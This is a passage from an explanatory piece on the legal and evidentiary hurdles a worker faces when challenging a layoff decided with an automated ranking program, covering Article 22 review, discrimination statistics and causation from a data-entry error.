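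If the worker relies on Article 22, she needs to show that the manager's review was a formality. The best evidence would be how long the manager had the list open, whether the manager looked at any shift records and how often the manager had rejected a name before. The firm holds all of this evidence. The Uber ruling helps, because the court did not simply accept the company's word that people had reviewed the cases. In California, the worker first has to learn that the firm used a program. She may never find out if the firm sends no notice because it claims that the manager's judgement was the main basis for the decision.

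Discrimination is hard to prove in a small layoff. If a firm with 50 women and 50 men lays off eight women and two men, women were four times as likely as men to lose their jobs. But if the firm had drawn names at random, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would still happen about 9% of the time. Courts often look for a result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time, which here would take nine women and one man. A software supplier could combine results from many employers to test for bias, but a dismissed worker would need a court order to do the same.

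Even if she proves the typing error, she may also have to show that it caused her layoff. With the correct figure she might have ranked 70th out of 100 and stayed, or 93rd and still lost her job. To find out, someone would have to run the same version of the program again with four absences instead of 14 and the same data on her 99 colleagues. California's civil rights regulations make such a test more feasible by requiring employers to keep data from automated decisions for four years. But if the supplier has updated the program since the layoff and kept no copy of the old version, repeating the ranking may be impossible.
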